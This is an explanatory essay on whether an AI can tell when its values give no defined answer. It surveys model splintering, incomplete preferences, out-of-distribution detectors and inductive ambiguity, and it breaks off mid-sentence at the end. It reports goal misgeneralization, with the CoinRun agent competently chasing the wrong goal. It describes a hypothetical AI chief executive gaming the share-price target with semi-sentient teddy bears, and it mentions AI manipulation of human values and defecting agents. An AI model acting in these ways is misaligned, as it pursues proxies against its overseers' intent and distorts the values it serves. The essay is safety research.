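# Can an AI tell when a situation lies outside the range where its values are well defined?

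## What does it mean for values to give no defined answer?

Value learning is the area of artificial intelligence (AI) research on machines that infer what people want, mainly from their choices and judgements. Researchers turned to it because nobody has managed to write human values down as a list of rules. But a machine can only learn from a finite set of examples, and if it acts in the world it will meet situations outside that set. In some of these situations anyone could immediately say what the machine should do, while in others people have no answer themselves.

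A situation is underdefined for a person when their current values do not settle which option is better. The defined range is the set of situations in which those values do settle it. The definition is limited to current values because people often reach an answer later, by argument or by habit, and might have reached a different one by another route. "Having no answer" can refer to several quite different conditions, and how hard it is for an AI to notice that it has left the defined range depends on which of them it has to detect.

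### How an AI learns values from examples

The most common method starts with comparisons. Developers show a person two outputs of a language model, say two replies to the same medical question, and ask which is better. They collect many such choices from many people and use them to train a reward model, a neural network that takes in an output or an outcome and returns one number, higher for things that people would approve of more. The usual link between scores and choices is this formula, in which r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two options:

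P(a person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives the person a 50% chance of picking A. A 1-point lead for A raises the chance to 73%, and a 3-point lead raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the network until the formula fits the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developers then train a second system, such as the language model itself, to produce outputs that score well.

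The network returns a number for any input, including things that no one ever compared. Researchers call an input out of distribution when it is unlike the system's training examples. Suppose developers train an image classifier only on black cats and white dogs, then show it a white cat. A person would see a cat, but the classifier's output depends on whether it learned to rely on colour or shape, and the training pictures favour neither.

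The method rests on an assumption about what the comparisons measure. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, challenge what they describe as the dominant practice of treating preferences as an adequate representation of human values. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, identifies the same assumption and reports that philosophers increasingly doubt it. Only a narrow part of it matters here, namely that a person who clicked on A had a preference for the click to record. An interface with two buttons collects a click whether or not the person has a preference.

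### What the data settle and what people can answer

The training data can settle a new case that people have no answer to, or fail to settle one that people can answer.

| | People have an answer | People have no answer |
|---|---|---|
| The training data settle the case | One summary of an article invents a quotation and the other does not. Raters have judged thousands of such pairs the same way. | A race of beings enjoys the servitude for which its makers bred it. In every training example, getting what one wants went with a high score, so the score is high and confident. |
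| The training data leave the case open | A smiling customer leaves without filling in the satisfaction form. In training, smiles and good ratings always went together. Anyone can see that the customer was pleased. | A company grows companion toys partly from human brain tissue. No training example resembles them, and people do not know what to think. |

In the smiling customer case, the AI's examples fit two rules that disagree about the new situation, a condition known as inductive ambiguity. The AI can easily resolve it by asking a person for one more answer. In the companion toys case, a learner that notices the gap in its data will stop in the right place, but asking a person will help it little. The beings who enjoy their servitude are the hard case in the table, because people have no answer but the learner has a confident score, and so no uncertainty that would lead it to stop or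 ask.

That example comes from Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later at the company Aligned AI. His writings are the main source for this way of posing the problem. *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* takes the example from fiction, where willing slave races such as house elves are common. The words "willing" and "slave" ordinarily conflict, so the usual objections to slavery are weaker in this case but still apply.

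Data settle a case only relative to the rules a learner can consider, so whether this case belongs in the hard cell depends on the learner. If the learner had also considered the rule "people do well when they are free to want something else", which fits the same examples, it would have found its data divided, and the case would move to the row below. Armstrong gave a simple illustration in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). Each picture in his example shows two handwritten digits, one above the other, and they are always two zeros or two ones. A person sees two features that could determine the label, the upper digit and the lower. But each curve of each digit could determine it equally well, so the pictures contain hundreds of usable features, and which of them are worth telling apart depends on what else the AI sees.

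The labels themselves can also put a case in the hard cell. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, also by Armstrong, describes a 1950 survey of Americans. When asked first whether "communist" journalists could report freely from the United States, 36% agreed. When that question followed one about American journalists in the Soviet Union, 73% agreed. Suppose developers had trained a reward model on these answers. By the formula above, the option "let them report" would score 1.0 points higher than its opposite with data from the second ordering, and about 0.6 points lower with data from the first. With enough respondents, either figure would be precise, but neither would indicate that, if the two samples were alike, at least 37 people in every hundred would have answered differently had the questions come in the other order. Armstrong regards such people's values as underdetermined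 and thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer was the real one.

### Ignorance, disagreement and indifference

A patient who cannot choose between two drugs because she does not know their side effects has no gap in her values, since she would choose if she knew them. In principle, one can therefore distinguish ignorance from the lack of a defined answer by supplying the facts and checking whether the person still cannot choose.

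In a comment on Armstrong's *Defining the ways human values are messy* (2018), zulupineapple argued that what looks like underdefined values is mostly a failure to foresee consequences. Someone who could live for a while in the world where he chose A, and then in the world where he chose B, would form a much firmer preference that was also harder to manipulate. This is surely right about many cases, and it is a reason not to call a choice underdefined merely because it feels difficult. But when the order of two survey questions changes people's answers about journalism, they haven't learned any new fact about it. A trial life may also produce a preference by changing the person. Someone who spends a year among contented servants may come to approve of the arrangement because he has got used to it. The year would then have given him new values without settling what his old ones implied.

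People can disagree even when each person's values give a defined answer. If half a town wants a bypass, the other half does not, and everyone is sure, then the town lacks only a common answer, and it needs a fair way to combine the residents' answers. Indifference is also a defined answer. A shopper who judges two identical tins of soup equally good loses nothing by flipping a coin to choose between them.

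A reward model trained on pooled choices cannot distinguish disagreement, indifference and the lack of an answer. A group split evenly between firm opponents will pick A half the time. So will a group whose members are all indifferent, or one whose members cannot say which they prefer and pick at random because they have to pick something. The model gives A and B equal scores in all three cases, and a system that maximises the score then treats them as interchangeable. That is correct for the indifferent group. In the divided group, half the members lose by an arbitrary choice, and where people could not say, the system makes a choice they had not yet made themselves.

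### Incomplete preferences

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, has a precise notion for the condition of having no answer. Write x ≿ y when a person holds x to be at least as good as y. Every pair of options then falls under one of three descriptions:

- The person strictly prefers x, written x ≻ y, when x ≿ y holds and y ≿ x does not (or the other way round, if she prefers y).
- The person is indifferent, written x ∼ y, when both hold.
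- The options are incomparable for that person, written x ∥ y, when neither holds.

A preference is complete if x ≿ y or y ≿ x holds for every pair of options, and incomplete if neither holds for at least one pair, which is then called incomparable. Two numbers are always comparable, because either one is larger or they are equal, so a single reward function cannot represent incomparability. Armstrong remarks in passing that reward functions impose a total order while preferences need not.

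From the outside, incomparability looks like indifference, because in both cases the person declines to rank one option above the other. The small-improvement test tells them apart. Take a woman who can become a nurse on $60,000 a year or a cellist on $45,000, and who prefers neither career to the other. Now raise the nurse's pay by $500. She certainly prefers nursing at $60,500 to nursing at $60,000. Had she been indifferent between nursing at $60,000 and the cello, then nursing at $60,500 would be better than something exactly as good as the cello, and so better than the cello. In symbols, with N for nursing, N⁺ for nursing with the raise and C for the cello:

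if N⁺ ≻ N and N ∼ C, then N⁺ ≻ C.

But even with the raise, she still cannot say which option she prefers. So she was not indifferent between N and C to begin with, and since she preferred neither, they were incomparable for her.

Larger sums show roughly how wide the gap is. Perhaps she would turn nursing down at $40,000, accept it at $90,000, and be unable to decide anywhere in the $50,000 range between. An indifferent person would have no such range, because there would be a single salary at which one extra dollar decided the matter.

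The test cannot distinguish incomplete values from ignorance. If the woman believes that one of the careers would suit her much better but does not know which, a $500 raise will not settle her choice either. To show that her values are incomplete, one would have to settle the facts before offering the raise. Even then, a sceptic can reply that she does not know her own deeper values, and no offer of money refutes that. Whichever explanation is right, the test does show that she does not value the two careers exactly equally.

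One way to represent incomplete preferences numerically is to use a set of scoring functions instead of one, and to say that a person prefers x to y only when every function in the set ranks x higher. Suppose two functions both score the cello at 10, but one scores nursing at 12 and the other scores it at 9. A raise worth 0.1 for nursing changes its scores to 12.1 and 9.1, so the functions still disagree about which career is better. The theory of belief has a close parallel. *Should you go with your best guess?* examines whether a person must always hold one outcome to be more likely than another, less likely or exactly as likely, or may sometimes hold none of these views. Writers who allow the last option often model it with imprecise probabilities, which use a set of probability functions instead of one. This parallel concerns only beliefs, and a person may be sure of all the probabilities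 and still not know how to weigh a career in music against one in medicine.

### Model splintering

The formal definition doesn't explain why values would sometimes give no defined answer. Armstrong's explanation, in *Reward splintering for AI design*, starts with the words people use to state their values. He argues that most descriptive labels stand for bundles of features that happen to occur together. Happiness today goes with smiling, with certain chemicals in the brain and with saying "I am happy" in surveys, and people assume that a happy being is biological and has a continuous experience and identity. Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where such features stop occurring together, so that the label no longer clearly applies.

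Someone with frozen face muscles cannot smile but can certainly be happy. It is less obvious whether happiness is possible for a person with anterograde amnesia, who forms no new memories, or for a short program that prints "I am happy" forever. Armstrong would call the amnesiac happy and use another word for the program, but he treats both as judgement calls.

Splintering comes in degrees. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong described a scale that runs from trivial questions, such as whether a car in a new colour is still a car, to changes in the basic picture of what the world contains. Sometimes the old concept has one clear successor, as energy did when physicists moved from Newton's theory to Einstein's, and sometimes it has several. The everyday notion of temperature led to both the physicist's quantity and the study of how warm or cold people feel, and the name fits both equally well.

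Armstrong's *“Generalised” models* formally describes a model as a triple {F, E, Q}, where F is a set of features, E is the set of environments the model covers, and Q is a probability distribution that links the features to one another. When an AI learns something new, it moves to a richer model with more features or more environments. Splintering becomes a problem if the AI's reward depends on one of the old features and there are now several ways to carry that reward over to the new model. Armstrong calls this reward splintering.

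A service robot shows how it happens. After each encounter the customer clicks either "happy" or "disappointed", and the robot receives a reward of 1 or 0. Call the click C. Later the robot learns to recognise smiles; call these S. In all its training data C and S agree, so that

R = αC + (1 − α)S

fits the data perfectly for every α between 0 and 1. As yet no harm is done, because whatever raises one raises the other. Then a customer smiles and leaves without clicking. Now C is 0, S is 1 and R equals 1 − α, which may be any number from 0 to 1.

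*Reward splintering for AI design* describes other ways the same problem can arise. An AI that serves as both police officer and social worker may have been rewarded for enforcing the law and for making people happy on separate occasions, and then face a case where it can do only one of them. The AI may also cause the splintering itself. "Enforce the law" had a clear meaning during training, when the law was fixed, but an AI with enough power can get the law changed. More knowledge can sometimes help. The AI in the first example might come to see both of its old rewards as instances of what its programmers approve of, and this broader feature could still apply when the two conflict.

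Scientists can split a concept as convenience dictates, but when the concept is an AI's target, splitting it changes what the AI tries to do. If amnesiacs do not count as having "true happiness", an AI whose job is to increase happiness no longer has any reason to protect theirs and may sacrifice it for something else.

All this can happen to a machine even when there is no gap in human values. People know that the customer who smiled was pleased. The situation becomes underdefined when the human concept splinters along with the machine's. More feedback solves the problem when only the machine's concept splinters, but it isn't enough by itself when both do.

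### Armstrong's examples

According to *Beyond the human training distribution*, people also have a training distribution, made up of the real and imagined situations over which they hold firm or vague preferences. The paper tells a story intended to fall outside it. A company's owners train an AI chief executive to maximise the share price, using examples of good and bad business decisions. The AI turns the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, rather than crudely hacking the stock ticker. The bears act as assistants and companions, and the AI hands out prototypes at the annual shareholders' meeting. As it planned from the start, the public is appalled, the government bans further production and the company closes, so the shareholders own the only such bears in existence and gain great prestige from them. The bears also turn out to be good listeners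 and skilled managers of their owners' social media accounts.

Armstrong finds two splinterings here. The first is that share price no longer tracks benefit to shareholders. This is unexpected but morally unsurprising, because one can try to put a value on the bears and compare it with the lost money. The second is the bears themselves, which people can judge only by analogy with pets, servants, or the use of human tissue in medicine. He expects most readers to react as he does: "I need to think about this more, and I need more information". That reaction comes partly from ignorance, because nobody in the story knows whether the bears suffer. Learning that they do not would remove some of the unease, but the questions about making a servant out of human brain cells would remain, and those questions put the case outside the range where values are well defined.

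Armstrong's second example is a communist Croatian Yugoslav nationalist. *Go west, young man!* places him in the 1990s, and Armstrong's slides place him in the 1980s. While Croatia was a republic within a communist Yugoslavia, his loyalties to party, republic and federation were compatible. When the federation broke apart, they no longer were, and nothing in his earlier convictions ranked them. He still has strong views, but the concepts they are about are no longer well defined. Armstrong thinks human preferences are generally like this. He compares them to a dying parent's instruction to "go west", given with an incomplete map. The instruction is clear until the traveller learns that the world is round.

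By Armstrong's own earlier definitions, the nationalist's values are contradictory rather than underdefined. Armstrong used "underdefined" only for matters on which people have no strong opinion and answer according to the phrasing, and "contradictory" for firm opinions that conflict. Armstrong acknowledged in the same text that there is no clear line between the two, since weak values in conflict become contradictory as they grow firmer. The label makes little difference to an AI that has to act on the man's behalf, because in either case his values do not settle which option is better.

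Armstrong's favourite example is whether the United States Constitution, which seemed to rule out secession, empowered the president to prevent it. The question had never come up, and nobody had decided it. James Buchanan held that secession was illegal but that the federal government had no authority to stop it. His successor, Abraham Lincoln, claimed war powers and stopped it. Armstrong regards Lincoln's reading as somewhat compatible with the precedents and as one of several ways to extend them. Neither president could put the question aside, as the reader of a thought experiment can, because doing nothing would also have decided it.

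### Underdefined but not undefined

Armstrong says in *Beyond the human training distribution* that our values outside the defined range are "under- (but not un-)defined", so not just any answer will do. People can extend their values to new cases in ways that are not stupid. The result may depend on which analogy comes to mind first or on how they heard of the case. But some results are rare, such as concluding that hacking the stock ticker is the right thing to do.

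If a person's values were wholly undefined, the set of scoring functions would contain every possible function, and the person would have no preference between any two options. If their values are underdefined, the set contains more than one function but still excludes a great many. In the example of the willing slave race, Armstrong thinks it clear that there is no point in freeing beings who do not want freedom. Whether one should alter their desires is much less clear. Whether anyone should have created them is a separate question, and he sees a good initial case against it. All three questions arise in the same imagined world, so a whole scenario is rarely underdefined. Values are underdefined for comparisons between particular options, and a detector that only sorted scenarios into familiar and strange would miss this.

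### Why the stakes can be high

Most of these examples are mild, since an AI that misjudges what to do with a few hundred teddy bears does limited harm. Armstrong worries about underdefined situations in which a very large possible good has to be weighed against a very large possible harm. One is the repugnant conclusion of population ethics, the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones. The theory that adds up everyone's welfare implies this claim, and Armstrong would not want humanity to build that world and only then discover an overlooked argument against the theory.

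Another example concerns whole brain emulations, which are computer copies of human minds. Suppose they would end death and most suffering, but imperfectly. Armstrong asks how much change of personality we would accept in return, and whether we would accept people keeping their past as stored images and videos but losing the inner memory of it. Armstrong also asks whether we would accept an extra 1% risk of human extinction to avoid outcomes like these. People have no ready answer, and a mistake in either direction could be enormous and hard to reverse.

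An advanced AI could not simply avoid such questions. *Beyond the human training distribution* describes a hypothetical AI that sets up a company as cheaply as possible and foresees that one recruit will spend his salary on making the teddy bears himself. It could hire someone else at a higher cost, but to decide whether that is worth the money, it would already need some estimate of how bad the bears are. An AI might also bring about the answer it then obeys. If a person's verdict depends on which question comes first, whoever chooses the order can determine the verdict. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong gives this as his reason for looking at ways to stop an AI from manipulating the values it is supposed to serve.

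In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong provisionally proposes a default penalty. When the usual connotations of a strong preference no longer hold together, the AI should treat the situation as bad and avoid it unless other preferences outweigh the penalty. A commenter objected that this favours the status quo, asking whether we would be so sure that we ought to change a world of contented servants if it already existed. Armstrong accepts this bias for the sake of prudence. He also concedes that the rule can give the wrong result, since the older connotations of sexuality no longer hold together either, and people may on reflection be quite content with that. A more basic limitation is that the penalty applies only where the AI has recognised that the connotations no longer hold. In the case of the willing servants, the reward model assigns a high score with high confidence,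 so the AI has no reason to check.

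## Why is it not enough to notice that an input is unfamiliar?

Armstrong's default penalty needs a trigger. One existing candidate is an out-of-distribution detector, which compares each new input with the training data and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. These detectors have been common since about 2016, mostly alongside image classifiers, and engineers can build them without specifying any human values. If values stopped being well defined exactly where inputs became unfamiliar, an AI could respond to the alarm by pausing to ask a person.

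### How the detectors work

A detector of this kind computes a score for an input x and compares it with a threshold. The simplest score uses the classifier's own output. For each label c the classifier returns a probability p(c | x), and these probabilities sum to 1. The detector takes the highest,

s(x) = max_c p(c | x),

and flags the input if that number is low. A cat-or-dog classifier that returns 0.98 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog" raises no alarm, while 0.55 and 0.45 might. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found this old method still competitive with its many successors.

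Another score measures distance. Before it assigns a label, the network turns the image into a list of numbers, its features, written e(x). Engineers compute the average μ_c of these lists for each label, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary in training and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest average is

d(x) = min_c √((e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)).

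With one label and one feature, this reduces to |x − μ| / σ, the number of standard deviations between the input and the mean.

A generative model learns the distribution of its training inputs and assigns a likelihood p(x) to any new input. A low likelihood marks the input as unfamiliar. For images, researchers often report likelihood in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / D, where D is the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a more likely image.

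An autoencoder consists of a network f that compresses the input into a short code and a network g that rebuilds the input from that code. The score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − g(f(x))‖². Because both networks are fitted only to training inputs, a large error suggests that the input is unlike them.

Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

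### A morning in a care home

Suppose a robot has learned to help residents out of bed from recordings of mornings on which helping was right. Its detector uses two features. The light in the room averages 500 lux with a standard deviation of 50. The number of times a resident says "no" while getting up (to sugar, to the radio, to the blue cardigan) averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the two vary independently, the distance is

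d = √(((light − 500) / 50)² + ((noes − 4) / 1.5)²).

The engineers set the threshold at 3, which about one ordinary morning in ninety would exceed if both features followed bell curves.

On Tuesday the room has brighter lamps, and the light reads 800 lux. The resident says "no" four times. The brighter light alone makes the distance √(6² + 0²) = 6, so the robot stops and leaves her in bed. On Wednesday the old lamps are back. She says "no" five times, the fifth in answer to the robot's offer to lift her. The distance is √(0² + 0.67²) = 0.67, so the alarm does not sound, and the robot lifts her against her will.

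Wednesday's case has a clear answer, which the robot gets wrong, but a small change would make the case underdefined. Suppose she has dementia, and years ago she asked her carers in writing to get her up every morning, whatever she might say later. Many people would not know which of her two wishes should count. The distance would still be 0.67, and it would also be 0.67 if the fifth "no" had been about marmalade.

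An engineer could add a feature for what the resident is refusing, and Wednesday would then lie far outside the training data. But she would add it because she knows that consent matters and lamps do not. Li and colleagues had the same problem with images. For four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they kept only the combinations of features that best distinguished a particular unfamiliar data set from ImageNet. This improved Mahalanobis detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked for one unfamiliar set made the detector worse on others, and familiar examples alone gave them no way to choose the right combinations in advance.

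### Failures on images

These detectors often fail to identify unfamiliar inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. It averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on held-out pictures from the same set and 2.389 on photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so the model rated the unfamiliar images as more likely. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the difference comes to about 3,300 bits. The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits (2.958 against 1.833), and with two other types of generative model. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not rate the animals and vehicles as more likely.

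Such results are possible partly because the likeliest point need not be a typical one. A sample from a standard bell curve in 1,024 dimensions will lie about 32 units from the centre, and practically none will land near the centre, although the density is highest there. Li and colleagues add that p(x) is the wrong quantity to use, because whether x is foreign depends on the ratio p(x | foreign) / p(x), and a model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator. In their one-dimensional example, familiar data are centred on 0 and foreign data on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the familiar data assigns −2 and 2 the same density and achieves an AUROC of about 0.86. A grossly wrong model, centred far to the left, assigns lower density to points further right and achieves about 0.92.

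Classifiers have a different weakness, because they learn only what helps to separate the labels they were given. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above guessing. Methods based on output probabilities did little better in a larger test with 14 networks. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images, they also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. These methods can also raise false alarms, because a familiar photograph that shows two labelled objects can split the probability between both labels.

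*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a classifier that researchers deliberately trained badly, using 20 photographs with snow behind every wolf and no husky. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. Ten students trusted it to work in the real world, but only three did after seeing which parts of each image drove the prediction. A husky in the snow has the features this classifier uses to identify a wolf, so a detector that relies on the classifier's output may have nothing to flag. The same problem would arise with a reward model that had learned smiles instead of happiness.

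Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies. Adding a label for "anything else" worked only when the foreign examples in training resembled the later ones. After training with cups and skyscrapers as the foreign examples, a network recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters. Training a network to give uncertain predictions on a wide range of outliers improved detection on most benchmarks, but it reduced accuracy on familiar objects under harmless changes by over 10%. Increasing scale helped, but slowly. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, any detector would still have more than 5% error on a hard benchmark.

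### What a learner can be guaranteed to detect

Could a better algorithm do away with these failures? Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 conference paper, study that question formally. During training the learner sees only familiar data. In use, a fraction α of inputs comes from an unknown foreign source, and the learner's risk is

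R = (1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out,

where R_in counts its errors on familiar inputs and R_out its errors on foreign ones. Detection is learnable if some algorithm approaches the lowest achievable risk as the training data grow, for every pair of sources under consideration. Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the pairs may be anything at all. The training data are the same whatever the foreign source is, so the learner must give the same answer in all those worlds, and where familiar and foreign inputs overlap the best answer differs from one world to another.

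*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and foreign inputs never overlap and the number of examples needed may vary without limit from case to case. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its points, and a gap may contain foreign inputs or familiar ones that haven't appeared yet. The paper also proves that detection is learnable under some conditions. If every foreign input lies more than some known distance τ from every familiar one, the learner can safely accept anything within τ of a training example, and with enough examples this covers nearly all familiar inputs. Detection is also learnable when the distributions are smooth enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks because real data often have such properties.

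The range where a person's values are well defined has no such margin. In the care home, the marmalade, the refusal and the dementia case all have the same features, and this overlap makes detection impossible. Better features would separate them, but the guarantee would then depend on whoever chose the features.

### Language models and agents

Detecting unfamiliar inputs to language models now takes much less computation, and on some tests it is much more accurate. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) treats the safety of a language model as novelty detection. Its system learned from about 40,000 harmless prompts and no harmful ones. Three networks convert each prompt into a point in space, and the system compares that point's position with those of its neighbours from the harmless set. At a threshold that caught 95% of the toxic text, it wrongly flagged between 2%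 and 19% of safe prompts across six benchmarks. Nine standard detectors, adapted to text, wrongly flagged at least 87%. Running the check during text generation slowed the model by about 6% or less.

The developers reported these figures themselves, and their test made detection easier. The safe examples were instructions to AI assistants, while much of the toxic material came from social media, so a detector that could only distinguish instructions from social media posts would have scored well. On XSTest, where harmful requests are worded much like harmless ones, the same version of the system had an AUROC of 0.58 and wrongly flagged 88% of safe prompts. Its results on BeaverTails, another collection of harmful text, were almost as poor.

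There is also no settled method for building such detectors. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that further training on familiar text can improve detection, whereas Ganguly and colleagues cite evidence that training for a particular task breaks up the clusters that detection relies on. Some methods in the survey use a language model to generate examples of unfamiliar categories in advance, which can widen coverage, but only to the categories the model generates.

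Agents, which act over many steps, pose a harder problem because they can stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first demonstrations of this. In a video game called CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right of the level. When the researchers move the coin, the agent jumps skilfully over obstacles, passes the coin and continues to the right-hand wall.

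In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let this agent ask an expert for its next move whenever a detector was triggered. Detectors based on the agent's output probabilities were mostly triggered at the wall, after the agent had missed the coin. Detectors that looked for unusual observations did better, but no better than asking at random moments. To find out why, they trained two more systems on the altered levels to decide when to ask. The system given the raw screen asked on 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and on none without it. The system given only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and on 13.4% without it. Apparently the agent's features did not represent the coin at all, because going right had always been enough in training. A detector built on those features therefore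 could not detect that the coin had moved.

A follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), summarised in Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, had slightly better results. This time, the expert took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. One of the two best methods was now to ask when the highest output probability fell below a threshold. The other was to ask with a fixed probability at every step, so that an agent that kept going would eventually get help. More elaborate detectors did not beat asking at random. Plaut points out that waiting to get help works in CoinRun only because running to the wall does no harm.

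### The case for a crude alarm

Novelty detection can still be useful. Plaut argues that an AI will keep meeting new situations whatever its training, and that the training data cannot resolve some of them. His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter and now finds a vase there. Its training data don't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. A novelty detector could flag the vase without that information. It would probably also flag the semi-sentient teddy bears, and that would be correct for this question, since the bears are both unfamiliar and underdefined.

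A discussion on an AI forum, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, shows the appeal and the limits of an alarm for unfamiliar inputs. The questioner conjectured that an agent too far from its training data to be aligned would also be too far from it to act intelligently, and asked for counterexamples, such as a fighting machine that defects to another army and keeps its skills. One reply pointed to the experiments on goal misgeneralization, and the CoinRun agent seems to be a small counterexample. Another participant proposed a controlled shutdown whenever an autoencoder could not compress the input well enough. For example, if a factory robot chasing a dropped part opens the emergency exit, the daylight and open sky produce a large reconstruction error, and a simpler controller stops the robot.

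Checking for high reconstruction error would work in the door example. But a respondent imagined the factory installing a new machine with its own AI. Although the robot has never dealt with another AI, the machine may look enough like ordinary factory equipment to compress well, in which case the check would not flag it. Low reconstruction error also doesn't show that the compressed code represents the scene as people would understand it.

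Unnecessary stops may reduce an AI's helpfulness only slightly, at least in some settings. Plaut reports an experiment with 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks that involved tools such as web browsers. A prompt that told the models to quit when they could not rule out harm, or lacked the information to act safely, raised average safety by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The experiment had no control prompt that only mentioned safety, so the option to quit may not explain the whole gain.

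Some theory also supports caution. Plaut and his collaborators proved that an agent can do nearly as well as a human mentor, even where mistakes are irreparable, while asking for help less and less often. The agent asks when its situation is far from everything it has met. The proof assumes that the agent measures this distance perfectly and that what is right in one situation is also right in nearby ones. The second assumption is reasonable for much physical work, but it fails for the care-home robot. The robot's recordings include mornings with five harmless noes, and those mornings are at zero distance from the morning of the refusal.

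### What a perfect novelty alarm would still get wrong

Suppose engineers solved all these problems and built a detector that flagged every input unlike the training data and no others. It would still raise false alarms if it were used to detect when a situation lies outside the range where an AI's values are well defined. Some would come from changes that don't affect the right answer, such as new lamps or a cartoon in place of a photograph. Li and colleagues point out that people often want a system to carry on correctly in these cases. Other false alarms would come from events that are new in substance but easy to judge. If the care-home robot has never seen a fire, smoke in the corridor is completely unfamiliar, but everyone agrees that the residents should get out, and the robot would be making a serious mistake if it stopped and waited for an answer.

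Misses, where the input is familiar but the values are not well defined, would be harder to spot. The survey question about communist journalists, whose answers depended on question order, used plain words on a topic that respondents knew from the newspapers. The case of the willing servants can also be described in plain words. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about abortion, secession and the repugnant conclusion. People write at length about questions they cannot settle, so these may be more familiar to the model than settled ones.

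The results above don't show how large either error is. The benchmarks label an input by its source data set or by whether it is harmful, and none records whether people's values settle the case.

An input can also become familiar while the AI's values stay the same. A participant in the forum discussion suggested adding whatever had surprised the robot to its training data, then noticed that a robot doing this unsupervised could freeze at the exit, learn the outside world, and keep walking. Similarly, an AI that met the teddy bears often enough would stop finding them strange, and its alarm would stop going off even though no one had decided what people owe to the bears.

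## Can a learner tell when its training data leave the answer open?

An out-of-distribution detector compares a new input with old ones. A learner can also check whether the rules that fit its training data agree about the new input. In the smiling customer example, a learner that kept track of both "reward clicks" and "reward smiles" would have found the conflict even if the customer looked ordinary.

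Let H be the set of rules, or hypotheses, that the learner can consider, and let V be the set of rules in H that match every training example. A new case x is inductively ambiguous if V contains two rules h and h′ with h(x) ≠ h′(x). For some learners that use this test, researchers have proved that every output is either a correct answer or a request for help. The proofs assume that each case has a correct answer, so they don't cover underdefined cases, which have none.

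### The tank story

The usual illustration is a story that *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) repeats from a 1992 text by Dreyfus and Dreyfus. In the story, the US Army trained a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did so well on so little data that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American tanks on a cloudy day.

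The story may never have happened. Taylor and colleagues call it a parable, and its details vary. In another version, the network has to distinguish photographs of a forest with hidden tanks from photographs of the same forest without them. Better-attested cases show the same mistake. Taylor and colleagues report one from a conversation with Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days. A classifier identified the bugs very accurately, but did so by the size of the bubbles in the slides. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the error of the CoinRun agent, which runs past the coin to the right-hand wall. Placing the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level removed the error, and the agent then reached coins anywhere.

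More varied data can therefore remove an ambiguity, but the developers have to know which feature to vary. In a 2014 research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein named the problem of getting the learner to find the ambiguity by itself "inductive ambiguity identification". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses a similar term for agents, "goal-environment ambiguity", when two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

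Taylor and colleagues would want the learner in the tank story to recognise that its data contain no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and to ask the user about them, without asking more than it needs to. An ordinary neural network does not do this, because it settles on one boundary, often a very simple one, and tends to be overconfident about it. A Bayesian classifier, which keeps a probability for every setting of its parameters, could become uncertain about a Soviet tank on a cloudy day. But it would need a variable for how much the light matters, and the right variables are hard to provide.

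### Learners that know what they know

In 2008 Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced a framework called "knows what it knows", or KWIK. For each case, the learner outputs either a prediction or ⊥, which means "I don't know". After a ⊥, it sees the correct label. Every prediction must be accurate, and the number of ⊥ outputs must stay below a bound fixed in advance, no matter how many cases arrive or in what order.

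The simplest version has a finite set H of deterministic rules, one of which, h*, is true. The learner works as follows:

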